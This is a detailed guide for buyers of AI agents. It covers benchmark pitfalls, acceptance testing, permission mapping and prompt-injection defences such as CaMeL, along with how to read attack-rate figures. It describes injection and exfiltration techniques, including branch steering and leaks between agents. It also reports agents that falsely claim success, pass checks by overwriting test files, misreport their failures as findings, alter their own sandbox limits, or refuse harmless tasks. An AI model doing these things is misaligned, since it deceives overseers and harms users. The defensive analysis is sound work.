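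In this example, multiplication underestimates how consistently the model succeeded. If each run had an independent 92% chance of success, the model would have passed only about 16 tasks all three times. It did better because its failures were concentrated in one task. Concentrated failures are easier for a buyer to manage because staff can do the difficult task themselves, whereas random failures require someone to check every result.

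Running the same tasks again shows how consistent an agent is on them, but not how it would do on other tasks. *AssetForge* (2026), a study of how to train office agents, ran AutomationBench's 600 public tasks three times and pointed out that this did not amount to 1,800 different tasks.

Shepard and Salimans report that AutomationBench scores usually vary by less than 1% from run to run. But an agent could get the same overall score by completing a different set of tasks each time, so a department that depends on one procedure could see it succeed in one run and fail in the next.

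### Faulty graders

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) found that an agent returning only empty replies scored 38% on the airline section of τ-bench, which tests how agents handle customers' requests. An agent built on GPT-4o, then a leading OpenAI model, scored 35%. Some of the requests are impossible under the airline's rules, such as changing a ticket that doesn't allow changes, and the correct response is to leave the booking alone. The agent that did nothing passed all of these tasks, which accounted for its entire score.

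Zhu and colleagues give two conditions for a sound test. The task must require the ability in question, and the check must pass only correct work. Of the ten widely used tests they examined, seven failed the first condition and seven failed the second. In SWE-Lancer, a programming test, an agent could score 100% without writing any working software by overwriting the files that contained the checks with a statement that is always true.

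Faults in a test can also lower a score. Zhu and colleagues found that 13 of the 46 tasks in the Chrome section of the original OSWorld no longer worked because the websites had changed. This lowered one agent's score in that section by 28 percentage points. Tests on live services are more realistic than simulations, but they need constant upkeep because the services change.

Newer tests fix some of these faults. *Occamy-1.0* (2026) reports that AutomationBench 1.0.6 no longer gives credit for conditions that were already true at the start. For OSWorld 2.0, two people completed each task independently, and the developers looked for ways an agent could earn credit without doing the work. One task was to find the shortest walking route, but the scoring program checked only the stops, so a driving route would also have passed.

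These repairs make recent scores more trustworthy, but buyers still need to inspect a seller's own test. They can learn a lot by asking what an agent that does nothing would score and whether a person who did the job properly would pass.

An agent's own report of success is no substitute for checking its work. In the AutomationBench results from April, Opus 4.7 wrongly reported success in 72% of its failures, GPT-5.4 in 84% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 91%. In a typical case, the agent processed only some of a list of twelve e-mails, then reported that it had finished.

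### What a time horizon measures

Sellers and journalists often describe progress in hours, as in "agents can now do a day's work". The usual source is METR, a nonprofit that times skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and has AI models attempt the same tasks. Models generally succeed less often as the tasks get longer. A model's time horizon is the task length, measured in human working time, at which it succeeds on half of its attempts.

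In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported for METR in November 2026 that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about one hour in March 2025.

Saying that an agent "works for 27 hours on its own" misstates this result. A skilled person would need 27 hours for the task, but the agent may take far less time or far more. The 50% threshold means that a manager who assigned ten tasks of that length should expect the agent to complete about five. The tasks an agent completes 95% of the time are much shorter, and a reader can't work out their length from the 27-hour figure alone.

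METR also tested work that requires judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. A long time horizon on software tasks is therefore weak evidence that an agent can plan or edit well.

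### Evidence from paid and everyday work

The Center for AI Safety and Scale Labs built the Remote Labor Index from projects that clients had paid for. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* describes 240 of them, collected from freelancers on Upwork, in fields such as architecture, video, audio and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. Three evaluators compare the agent's work with the professional's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it.

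The best agent completed 2.5% of projects to that standard when the index came out. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. The top score has risen sixfold in less than a year, and the leaderboard doesn't yet include Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra. Part of the rise comes from better harnesses and bigger budgets. The original agents could spend up to $30 on a project, while Fable 5 could spend $150 and had a second agent that criticised its work before submission. With about 240 projects, the 15.8% also has a margin of sampling error of nearly five points either way.

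None of the three Fable 5 projects that the center shows in detail would pass as finished work. For one of them, a bathroom redesign, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator, but the 3D model it was supposed to depict was crude and unfinished. An evaluator can catch this only by opening the 3D model in the proper software. The center also built an AI judge, tuned it to match human verdicts on older agents, and tested it on newer ones. The judge ranked the agents correctly but gave GPT-5.5 a success rate of 17.9%, nearly three times the human evaluators' figure. A seller's success rate may be similarly inflated if it comes from an AI judge.

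The index also shows that METR's measure doesn't apply to every kind of work. Agents were no less successful on projects that had taken people longer. They still couldn't do some jobs that are quick for a professional, such as transcribing music, but they needed only minutes for some that take a person hours.

In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested agents on the work of staff at Epoch AI, a research group. They graded the agents on tasks such as designing graphics and planning research, using the standards Epoch applies to employees. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65% of the requirements on average. Hong and colleagues count this as failure because Epoch would have rejected or revised every output if an employee had submitted it. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then reported these failures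 as an important finding about the models under test.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models in November, including the two in the title. None met the employee standard. Yet Epoch had already dropped one task, making a basic chart, from the October evaluation because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that task in its daily work.

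In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed the Remote Labor Index and two similar tests. They expect agents with better scores to be more useful, but consider the tasks too self-contained to show that an agent could take over a whole profession. The index, for example, leaves out all work that involves talking to the client.

Studies of companies and markets can measure what happens after a task is done. *AI boosts worker productivity* (MIT Sloan, September 2026) reports that Demirer, Musolff and Yang found AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. Downloads did not rise to match. Someone still has to decide what to build, review the code and find users, and faster coding does little to speed up those steps. A seller who advertises lines of code or tasks closed is therefore measuring an early stage of the work.

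This evidence supports a seller's claim that agents are improving quickly. They are also improving at tasks that a program can't check, since human evaluators judge the projects in the Remote Labor Index. But the evidence doesn't support a claim that an agent can replace an employee, because agents still fail most of those projects and the tests omit much of what employees do. The most useful advertised claims are about a particular procedure, and a buyer can test those directly.

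### A small acceptance test

The buyer first writes down the procedure, the success rate it needs and the mistakes it can't accept. For the mail assistant, the buyer might require a complete summary and a correct booking at least 90% of the time, and no messages sent to the wrong person. The buyer should test the product with the same version, settings and connected tools that staff will use.

Next, the buyer collects real requests from recent weeks and recreates each starting state in a test account that holds no confidential data. The requests should vary, in roughly the usual mix. If the buyer picks only difficult ones, the result will understate everyday performance. Difficult cases are worth testing separately. Examples include two colleagues with the same name, a meeting that has already moved, more messages than the mail tool returns at once, or a request where the right response is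 to ask a question.

Before the agent runs, someone who knows the work writes checks for each request, including checks that nothing changed that shouldn't have. A colleague then does a few of the tasks by hand to confirm that correct work passes. The buyer also runs the checks on an untouched test account to see what an agent that does nothing would score. Any task that passes on the untouched account needs another check, such as whether the agent explained why it made no booking.

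The number of tasks depends on the required success rate and on how many failures the buyer will allow. With the numbers below, an agent that falls short of the required rate has at most a 5% chance of passing by luck.

| Required success rate | Tasks if no failure is allowed | Tasks if one failure is allowed | Tasks if two failures are allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 14 | 22 | 30 |
| 90% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
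| 95% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

These figures come from the same multiplication as before. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time has a 4.7% chance of completing 29 different tasks without a failure, which is just under the limit. The buyer has to choose a row and column before testing starts, because adding tasks after a bad result or stopping early after a good one makes a lucky pass more likely.

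For the mail assistant, 46 tasks with one failure allowed is a reasonable but strict test. An agent with a true success rate of 95% would pass only about one time in three, and one with a true rate of 98% would pass about three times in four. A buyer who wants to lower the risk of rejecting a good product can use more tasks and allow more failures.

The buyer then takes the five most common requests and runs each one seven more times from the same starting state. With the first run, this makes eight runs of each and 81 runs in all. The repeats don't count towards the 46, but they show whether failures keep occurring on the same request or appear at random. Kryukov and Petrov paid $75 for their 63 runs of Fable 5.1, or about $1.20 each. At that price the whole test would cost under $100, though long desktop tasks can cost much more. Writing the checks will probably cost more than running the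 agent.

During the test, staff should also record how long they spend reading, correcting and redoing the agent's work, and compare the total with the time the job takes without the agent. An agent that saves ten minutes of writing but adds twelve minutes of checking saves no time on that task, whatever its success rate.

Suppose the assistant fails 3 of the 46 tasks. Its observed success rate is 93%, above the required 90%. With so few tasks, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 82% to 99%, so the assistant may fall short of the requirement even if the seller says it passed. The buyer can keep a person approving each booking, or ask the seller to fix the failures and repeat the test on 46 new requests.

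## Map what the agent is allowed to do

An acceptance test measures how the assistant handles ordinary requests, not what an attacker could make it do. That depends largely on the assistant's permission model, which is the set of rules for what it may read, what it may do, and who must approve its actions. A buyer can map these rules from the product's settings and tool descriptions without attacking the product.

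### Drawing the map

The buyer first lists every source the agent reads and who can write to it. The buyer then lists every account and file the agent's credentials can reach, whether or not the task needs them, and every action that affects anything outside the system, such as sending a message, or changes or deletes something inside it. For each source that outsiders can write to, the buyer checks whether its text could be in the model's context when the model chooses an action or fills in the details. If so, that source can influence the action.

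Suppose the mail assistant has three tools. The first searches the mailbox and returns messages. The second reads the calendar, creates entries and sends invitations to any address. The third sends mail to any address.

Anyone who knows the user's address can write to the mailbox. Outsiders can also write to the calendar by sending invitations with descriptions. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes both routes in a case study of a mail and calendar assistant. If another company runs the calendar's MCP server, that company can also send text to the model.

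The request to summarise unread mail and book a meeting needs twelve messages, but the search tool reaches the whole mailbox, including bank statements and password-reset links. Private text can leave through the sending tool, the description of an invitation, or even the answer on the screen. If the mail program loads images automatically, an injected instruction can make the agent add to its answer an image whose web address contains the private text, and loading the image sends that text to the attacker's server.

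The tracing is quick in an ordinary harness because the harness sends the model everything in one stream, so a stranger's e-mail can influence every later tool call. The buyer's main way to shorten the map there is to remove permissions. The table shows the effect of removing one at a time, assuming the mail program doesn't load images in answers.

| Permission removed | What a stranger's e-mail could still cause | What the user loses |
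|---|---|---|
| None | Private text goes to an outsider by mail or invitation. The agent makes a false booking or leaves a message out of the summary. | Nothing |
| Sending mail | Private text goes out by invitation. False bookings and omissions remain possible. | Replies and forwarding |
| Inviting outside addresses | Private text goes out by mail. False bookings and omissions remain possible. | Invitations to people outside the company |
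| Reading mail older than a week | All of the above, but only recent mail and the calendar are at risk. | Answers about older correspondence |
| Searching mail | Nothing, because the agent no longer reads e-mail. A stranger's calendar invitation could still make it mail out calendar entries. | The summary |

Removing only the sending tool still allows data theft, because the agent can put the same text in an invitation. If the buyer also limits invitations to colleagues, a stranger's e-mail can no longer make the agent send private data outside the company, and the agent can still do everything in the original request. However, it could still omit a message from the summary or invite a colleague to a meeting nobody wanted.

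### The lethal trifecta and the confused deputy

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) gives a shorter version of this check. An agent is open to data theft if it can read private data, is exposed to untrusted content and can send data out. The three-tool assistant meets all of these conditions.

A single tool can also combine them. Willison's example is GitHub's official MCP server. An agent connected to it could read an issue a stranger had filed in a public project, open the user's private projects and publish their contents in a pull request. A buyer who only looks for dangerous combinations of tools would miss this risk.

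Willison adds that vendors usually fixed such flaws by blocking the route through which data could leave, though the hostile text still reached the model. That fix covers only the product as shipped. A customer who connects another tool through MCP may open a new route, and the vendor can do nothing about it.

The trifecta describes data theft, so an agent can pass this check and still do damage. For example, the assistant in Dziemian and colleagues' scenario can hide a message about a deadline without any way to send data out. Ariel Fogel, a researcher at Pillar Security, said at a conference in June 2026 that attacks had already worked with only two of the three properties present (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*). Under Meta's "rule of two", an agent that works without human approval should have at most two of the properties in any session.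 Fogel considers both this rule and the trifecta useful for limiting damage but incomplete as defences.

The underlying problem is older than language models. In 1988 the programmer Norm Hardy described a compiler, a program that translates source code, on a computer that many customers shared. The compiler had permission to write to a protected directory because it kept usage statistics there, and the same directory held the billing records. When a customer who had no right to change the billing file named it as the output file, the compiler used its own permission and overwrote it. Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy because it held permissions from two parties and had no way to distinguish whose authority it was using.

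The mail assistant is also a confused deputy. A stranger can't open the user's bank statement but can write to the assistant, which has access to it. Hardy's remedy was to have the customer hand over the permission along with the file name, so the compiler could write only where the customer could. This is harder with a language model because an ordinary harness doesn't record whether the user's words or the stranger's led to a tool call.

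### What each control leaves open

Least privilege means giving a program only the permissions its task requires. For an agent, this mostly means narrow credentials, such as a key that can read one mail folder but can't send anything. Fogel also recommends credentials that expire quickly, so that an attacker has less time to use them. An attacker can still misuse whatever permissions remain. For example, an assistant that answers outsiders using information from a mailbox has to be able to read the mailbox and send replies, and a thief could use those same permissions to steal the information.

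An allowlist names the commands, websites or recipients that the agent may use without asking. Limiting recipients to the user's own company stops the agent from emailing outsiders, but as Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out, an attacker could still have the agent ask a coworker to approve something dangerous. Entries that are harmless on their own can also be dangerous together. For example, an agent that may only find and move files could find confidential ones and move them to a public network drive. Fogel reported that in some attacks the allowlist helped the attacker because it already contained the necessary commands.

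With per-action approval, the harness shows the user each sensitive action and waits for a decision. This works well for a mail assistant on a desktop, where the user can read the full text and the recipient's address before the message goes out. Checking the same message through a voice interface is much harder. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that even an attentive user can miss private data the agent has encoded in non-printing characters. A test discussed in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Willison, 2026) showed that people also approve harmful actions out of habit. Some products now have a classifier decide instead.

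Approving a tool gives less protection than approving an action. When a user connects an MCP server, they approve its tools as the operator describes them at that time. The operator can change the descriptions later, and each result adds text the user has never seen to the model's context. Tool output therefore stays on the map as an untrusted source after approval. A buyer can ask whether the harness detects a changed description and requests approval again.

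A file sandbox limits which files the agent's programs can read or change, and a network sandbox limits which addresses they can contact. A coding agent needs both, because a file sandbox alone would still let it send out any file it is allowed to read. If it had only a network sandbox, it could copy a password from elsewhere on the computer into a project that the user later publishes. Sandboxes also vary in strength, from operating-system rules for a single program to a virtual machine with its own operating system.

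A sandbox can't prevent misuse of what it allows. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) gives the example of a sandbox that permits outgoing mail, which an injected instruction can use to send private data. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that a sandboxed database agent can still leak data through the charts and analyses it returns. Fogel described cases in which the agent's own output had changed the limits of its sandbox, so the settings should be kept where the agent can't write to them. A sandbox changes little for a mail assistant, because the mailbox and calendar are on remote servers that the sandbox has to let it reach.

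A stop control lets someone halt the agent, but it can't recall an e-mail or undo a payment. Because an attack can be over within minutes, Fogel argues for monitoring that works as fast as the agent. Buyers should test whether the stop button also halts subagents and scheduled runs, and whether it cancels the agent's credentials.

### Guarantees and measured rates

These controls don't change how the model chooses among the actions it still has. Some researchers therefore try to design agents whose security doesn't depend on the model resisting an attack. Such a design can guarantee a security property under stated assumptions, however the attacker words the instructions. An attack success rate describes only the attacks that someone tried.

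A guarantee and a low measured rate of successful attacks can look the same in a table of results. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 949 attacked tasks. No attack succeeded against GPT-5.5, with or without CaMeL, a design that aims at a guarantee. Zero successes in 949 are compatible with a true rate of up to 0.4% for attacks like these. The result without CaMeL gives little information about a new kind of attack, and Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against reading it as general resistance. CaMeL, however, makes certain attacks impossible as long as its assumptions hold.

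Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six design patterns based on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action.

| Pattern | How it works | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model turns a request into one of a fixed list of actions and never sees the results. | Outside text has no influence, but the agent can't summarise or interpret anything it finds. |
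| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads outside text. | An attacker can change the contents of a planned call, such as the body of an e-mail. |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and may return only a restricted answer, such as yes or no. | A hostile document can get itself misclassified. |
| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools but never reads outside text. A second model reads the text but has no tools. | An attacker can falsify the values that the second model extracts. |
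| Code then execute | The model writes a complete program, which then calls the tools and any text-reading models. | An attacker can falsify the data that the program handles. |
| Context minimisation | The harness removes the user's prompt before the model writes its reply. | The pattern is for hostile prompts, so text from other sources needs separate protection. |

All six patterns limit what the agent can do. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think it unlikely that a general-purpose agent built on current models can give reliable guarantees, so they ask which narrower agents could. They expect a mail assistant to lose little capability, because what the messages contain should rarely affect which actions it takes or in what order.

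### CaMeL step by step

CaMeL combines the dual-LLM and code-then-execute patterns and adds checks on the data. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, most of them at Google or ETH Zurich, introduced it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). Willison, who proposed the dual-LLM pattern in 2023, called CaMeL the first defence he had seen that claimed strong guarantees (*CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, 2025).

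Suppose the user writes, "Tell whoever wants to meet on Thursday that two o'clock suits me." A planning model receives this request and the descriptions of the tools, but no mail. It writes a short program in a restricted form of the programming language Python, which in simplified form might look like this:

```
mail = search_mail("unread")
address = reader("Who wants to meet on Thursday?", mail)
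send_mail(to=address, text="Two o'clock suits me.")
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software and not a language model, runs the program line by line. The first line searches the mailbox and stores the messages under the name "mail", with labels that record where they came from and who may read them. The planning model never receives the messages.

On the second line, the interpreter passes the messages to the reader, a separate language model without tools. The reader must return its answer in a fixed format, here an e-mail address. Because the address comes from the messages, the interpreter gives it the same labels as the messages.

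On the third line, the interpreter checks the policy for outgoing mail before it sends anything. A policy might allow a message only if the user already trusts the recipient. In that case, the interpreter sends the message if the address belongs to a known contact, and otherwise it can ask the user to approve the message.

Suppose one of the messages contains an instruction to forward the user's bank statement. The model that reads the messages may try to follow it, but that model has no tools, and no line of the program forwards anything. This part of the guarantee, called control-flow integrity, means that untrusted text can't add an action to the program.

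A cleverer message could make the reader report the attacker's address as that of the person who wants to meet. The program would then run as planned but send the reply to the attacker. Debenedetti and colleagues used an attack like this to show that the dual-LLM pattern was not enough. In CaMeL, the labels and the policy on the third line are meant to catch it, so the protection depends on how good the policy is.

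*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) tests attacks that plant false data instead of instructions. They succeeded 23.1% of the time against CaMeL in its normal mode, and never in its strict mode. The strict mode also tracks indirect influence, such as when an untrusted value decides which part of the program runs. According to the study, complete policies are much harder to write for real products than for a benchmark.

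### Tasks solved with and without CaMeL

Peters-Gill and colleagues ran recent models with and without CaMeL on two tests. AssetOpsBench covers the maintenance of industrial equipment. MultiAgentDojo is an adaptation of AgentDojo, with tasks in email, banking, travel and the chat program Slack. In both, a main agent delegates work to specialised agents. The table shows the share of tasks each model completed when there was no attack. The first figure in each pair is without CaMeL, and the second is with CaMeL on every agent.

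| Model | AssetOpsBench, 112 tasks | MultiAgentDojo, 97 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 87.5% → 82.1% | 86.6% → 73.2% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 88.4% → 67.0% | 69.1% → 53.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.2% → 64.3% | 78.4% → 38.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.9% → 55.4% | 76.3% → 42.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 64.3% → 20.5% | 27.8% → 13.4% |

CaMeL reduced every model's success rate, though generally by less for stronger models. Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks in MultiAgentDojo, possibly because it recognised a security test, so its figures there are hard to interpret. It completed 91.1% of the other 45 tasks without CaMeL and 84.4% with it. Most figures in the table have a margin of error of six to ten points.

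The full design lowers task success more than these results show, because Peters-Gill and colleagues switched off the data policies. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that turning on the policy checks halved CaMeL's success rate on AgentDojo's banking tasks. A buyer who sees a task score for a CaMeL-based product therefore needs to know whether the policies were on.

Results from other tests vary widely. Tallam and Miller cite the original evaluation, in which 67% of AgentDojo tasks were solved. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports 29 of 97, or 30%, in a rerun with an adapted version of the released code, though none of 629 attacks succeeded. SecureClaw's developers ran that comparison, and their own competing defence solved 59 of the same tasks. Differences in models and set-up probably explain much of the spread, so you can't predict from these figures how a particular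 product would do.

How much a defence reduces task completion also depends on the kind of task. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared ten defences and found CaMeL the most effective overall, but it also reduced task completion the most on four of five models. Claude Haiku 4.5 completed 20 of 21 Slack tasks without CaMeL and only 5 with it, but completed 11 of 20 travel tasks either way.

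Most of the failures that Peters-Gill and colleagues examined happened because the agent had to commit to a plan before seeing any data. An ordinary agent that finds something unexpected can add a step, whereas CaMeL can follow only the branches that the planning model included in its plan. In some runs, a specialised agent couldn't find data for the requested dates and returned data for other dates, and the main program continued as normal. The planning model also needs the format of each tool's output in advance, so the researchers had to add this to the tool descriptions. A customer who connects poorly documented MCP servers would have to do the same.

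Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expected that a mail assistant would lose little. That may hold for "book the meeting", where the action is clear and only the details come from the mail, but it fails for "deal with whatever is in my inbox", where the messages determine the actions. CaMeL can't plan such a request in advance, and an ordinary agent is especially vulnerable to injection when given one. Ma and colleagues attacked an unprotected agent built on GPT-4o-mini with AgentDojo's standard injection. The attack succeeded in 87.5% of cases where the user had left the choice of action to outside text, and in 43.3% of cases where the request specified everything. The first figure comes from only 24 cases, but Gemini 2.5 Flash showed a similar gap. Staff can therefore reduce the risk from any agent by naming the action they want.

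### What the guarantee excludes

Debenedetti and colleagues say in their paper that their system, CaMeL, doesn't solve prompt injection. Someone has to write its policies and keep them up to date, and users who receive too many approval requests may stop reading them.

CaMeL also treats the user's request as trustworthy, so if the user pastes in text from a hostile website, the planning model reads it as part of the request. Control-flow integrity doesn't guarantee that an answer is true, either. A misleading message can still lead the agent to give the user a false summary, even if the agent takes no forbidden action.

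An attacker can also exploit the choices already in a plan. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a desktop. Plans for this work have to anticipate many possible screens, so they averaged about 40 branches, compared with four for AgentDojo tasks. One branch might close a cookie notice if it appears. In an attack the researchers call branch steering, they put a fake cookie notice in an advertisement, and the agent clicked it and went to the attacker's website. Policies are little help here because the same click may close a window or confirm a purchase, depending on what is on the screen. With the adapted design, leading models kept at most 57% of their original performance.

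The guarantee can also fail when one agent passes work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked it to send a colleague a summary of job applications. The main agent got the applications from a database agent, summarised them and put the summary into its request to a notification agent. The request also included an instruction that had been hidden in the database. The notification agent treated the whole request as trusted, so its planning model added a step that mailed the applicants' data to an outsider.

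Across the 949 attacked tasks, this weakness let 0.5% of attacks succeed against GPT-4.1 and 0.4% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, while none succeeded against the other three models. When Peters-Gill and colleagues passed instructions and data between agents through separate channels, no attack succeeded. The percentages are low, but the attacks weren't designed to exploit this weakness. More importantly for a buyer, a guarantee for each agent doesn't extend to the whole system, so products that use subagents also need to protect the messages between agents.

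Garby and colleagues found two ways CaMeL can leak secrets. First, CaMeL labels a variable as secret if a secret causes the program to change it, but not if a secret causes the program to skip the change. The unchanged variable can still reveal the secret, and a later line can send the variable to an outsider because it is unlabelled. Second, CaMeL retries a program after a failure. Whether a policy blocks an attempt can reveal one yes-or-no fact about a secret, and enough attempts can reveal all of it.

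### Later work and products

Two projects from 2026 try to strengthen the design. Garby and colleagues built an agent on their own small programming language and used a proof checker to prove that its labels control the flow of information as intended. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, the agent did about as well as CaMeL without policy checks. Two of 1,296 attacks still succeeded, so a proved property doesn't rule out every outcome that the benchmark counts as a successful attack. *CaMeLoT* (2026) adds checks that examine a plan before the agent runs it.

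The security company Sophos writes that no version of CaMeL is ready for production use. It also writes that no mainstream harness has adopted this kind of design, and gives Claude Code, Cursor, GitHub's Copilot agent and Gemini CLI as examples.

The closest commercial counterpart is FIDES, which Microsoft has added to Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced the release on May 20. FIDES labels each piece of content as trusted or untrusted and as public or private, and carries the labels through tool calls. Unlike CaMeL, FIDES lets the planning model choose one step at a time, while hiding the content of tool results from that model. Microsoft has also described prototypes that add the same kind of tracking to GitHub Copilot's command-line agent and to MCP.

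FIDES is part of a toolkit, so a seller can truthfully say its agent runs on Agent Framework without having turned this protection on. The buyer should ask which sources the seller labels as untrusted, which actions the policies check, and whether a failed check blocks the action or prompts the user. The three-tool assistant's policies need to cover calendar invitations as well as outgoing mail.

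## Read the published prompt-injection figures

Few products offer a guarantee like the one CaMeL aims for, so buyers of most agents have to judge a measured attack success rate. One model can have many such rates, and all those below are for Claude Opus 5. Most come from Anthropic's July system card for that model. The rows marked "later card" come from Anthropic's next card, for Fable 5.1.

| Rate | What it counts |
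|---|---|
| 0% | Attempts in a browser with Auto Mode on |
| 0.2% | Single attempts on the Gray Swan benchmark |
| 2.0% | Chance of at least one success in 15 attempts on that benchmark |
| 3.7% | Attempts in a browser without safeguards |
| 4.8% | Chance of at least one success in 15 attempts on an enlarged Gray Swan benchmark (later card) |
| 8.5% | Browser scenarios in which at least one of ten attempts succeeded, without safeguards |
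| 32.5% | Coding scenarios in which at least one of 200 attempts succeeded, without injection safeguards |
| 67.5% | The same count of coding scenarios (later card) |

A seller could truthfully advertise that Opus 5 resisted every attack, and a competitor could truthfully reply that attackers succeeded against it in two thirds of the coding scenarios.

### Attempts and scenarios

Suppose a tester wants to know whether an e-mail can make the mail assistant send out a bank statement. The scenario consists of the user's request, the mailbox, the tools and the attacker's goal. An attack is one hostile text planted in the mailbox, and an attempt is one run of the agent with that text in place. The tester can report the share of attempts that succeeded, or the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded.

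Anthropic gives both for each surface it tested. These results are for Opus 5 with extended thinking, in which the model reasons at length before it acts. In the last two columns, the first figure is without safeguards and the second is with them.

| Surface | Scenarios | Attempts per scenario | Attempts that succeeded | Scenarios broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 40 | 200 | 0.56% → 0.18% | 13 → 4 |
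| Desktop | 14 | 200 | 0.54% → 0.25% | 1 → 1 |
| Browser | 129 | 10 | 3.70% → 0% | 11 → 0 |

Without safeguards, about 45 of 8,000 attempts succeeded in coding and about 48 of 1,290 in the browser. The browser looks more than six times as dangerous as coding by the share of attempts that succeeded, but coding looks almost four times as dangerous by the share of scenarios in which any attempt succeeded. Neither ranking is sound, because the attacker had 200 tries at each coding scenario and only ten at each browser scenario. On the desktop, all of the roughly 15 successes came from a single scenario, and no attempt succeeded in the other 13.

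Older figures are easy to misread for the same reason. On a desktop, 17.8% of single attempts against Opus 4.6 succeeded without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, according to VentureBeat, the rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. These percentages match 11 and 8 out of 14, and Anthropic's later desktop tests used 14 scenarios. So 78.6% almost certainly means that a persistent attacker succeeded in 11 scenarios, not that four in five attacks work. If so, the safeguards protected three more scenarios out of 14, a modest gain for a buyer who expects persistent attackers.

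The reader also has to know what counted as a success. In Anthropic's browser test, a program inside each environment checked whether the injection had achieved its goal. Anthropic selected environments in which the agent always sees the hostile text, so the 3.7% is the success rate among attacks the agent has read. It excludes the many attacks an agent would never come across. TechRepublic similarly warns that OpenAI's figures measure successful attempts in test environments, not the probability of a breach in use.

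### From one attempt to fifteen

Attackers can try more than once, so a buyer often needs to convert the success rate for one attempt into a rate for several. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, and at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

You can check this formula against the Gray Swan benchmark, because Anthropic published results for both one attempt and 15 attempts. The July edition had 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives similar figures from an earlier Gray Swan test.

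| Model | One attempt | Number of attempts | Calculated | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (earlier test) | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (earlier test) | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |

The calculated figure is too high every time. Rounding explains some of the difference at the low end, since a published 0.2% could be anything from 0.15% to 0.25%, but it can't explain the gap for Sol.

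The main reason is that scenarios differ in difficulty. An average of 3.1% across 28 scenarios can mean that all of them are slightly vulnerable, or that a few are very vulnerable and the rest are safe. The table below shows three invented cases with the same average for one attempt.

| Vulnerable scenarios | Success rate in each of them | Average for one attempt | Average for 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
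| All 28 | 3.1% | 3.1% | 38% |
| 6 of 28 | 14.5% | 3.1% | 19% |
| 1 of 28 | 87% | 3.1% | 3.6% |

In the last case, the attacker breaks the one weak scenario almost at once, and every attempt on the other scenarios fails. Sol's reported 20.0% is close to the middle case. Many other mixtures would produce the same two numbers, so you can't tell from the averages how many scenarios were weak.

Differences between scenarios can only lower the result for several attempts. Applying the formula to an average rate therefore gives an upper limit, provided the attacks come from a fixed set. The limit doesn't hold for an attacker who learns from each failure, because later attempts may be better than the first.

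The number of attempts also changes how models compare. Anthropic writes that attackers were ten times as likely to succeed against Sol as against Opus 5, which is right for 15 attempts (20.0% against 2.0%). For a single attempt, they were about 15 times as likely. Both ratios are correct, so a seller can pick the more flattering one.

### Safeguards and settings

"With safeguards" can mean different things even within one company's system card. In the coding and desktop tests, Anthropic added prompt-injection probes, which check a tool's output before the model acts on it and flag text that looks like an injected instruction. In the browser test, it used Auto Mode, which also blocks dangerous actions, so an attack has to get past both the probes and the block.

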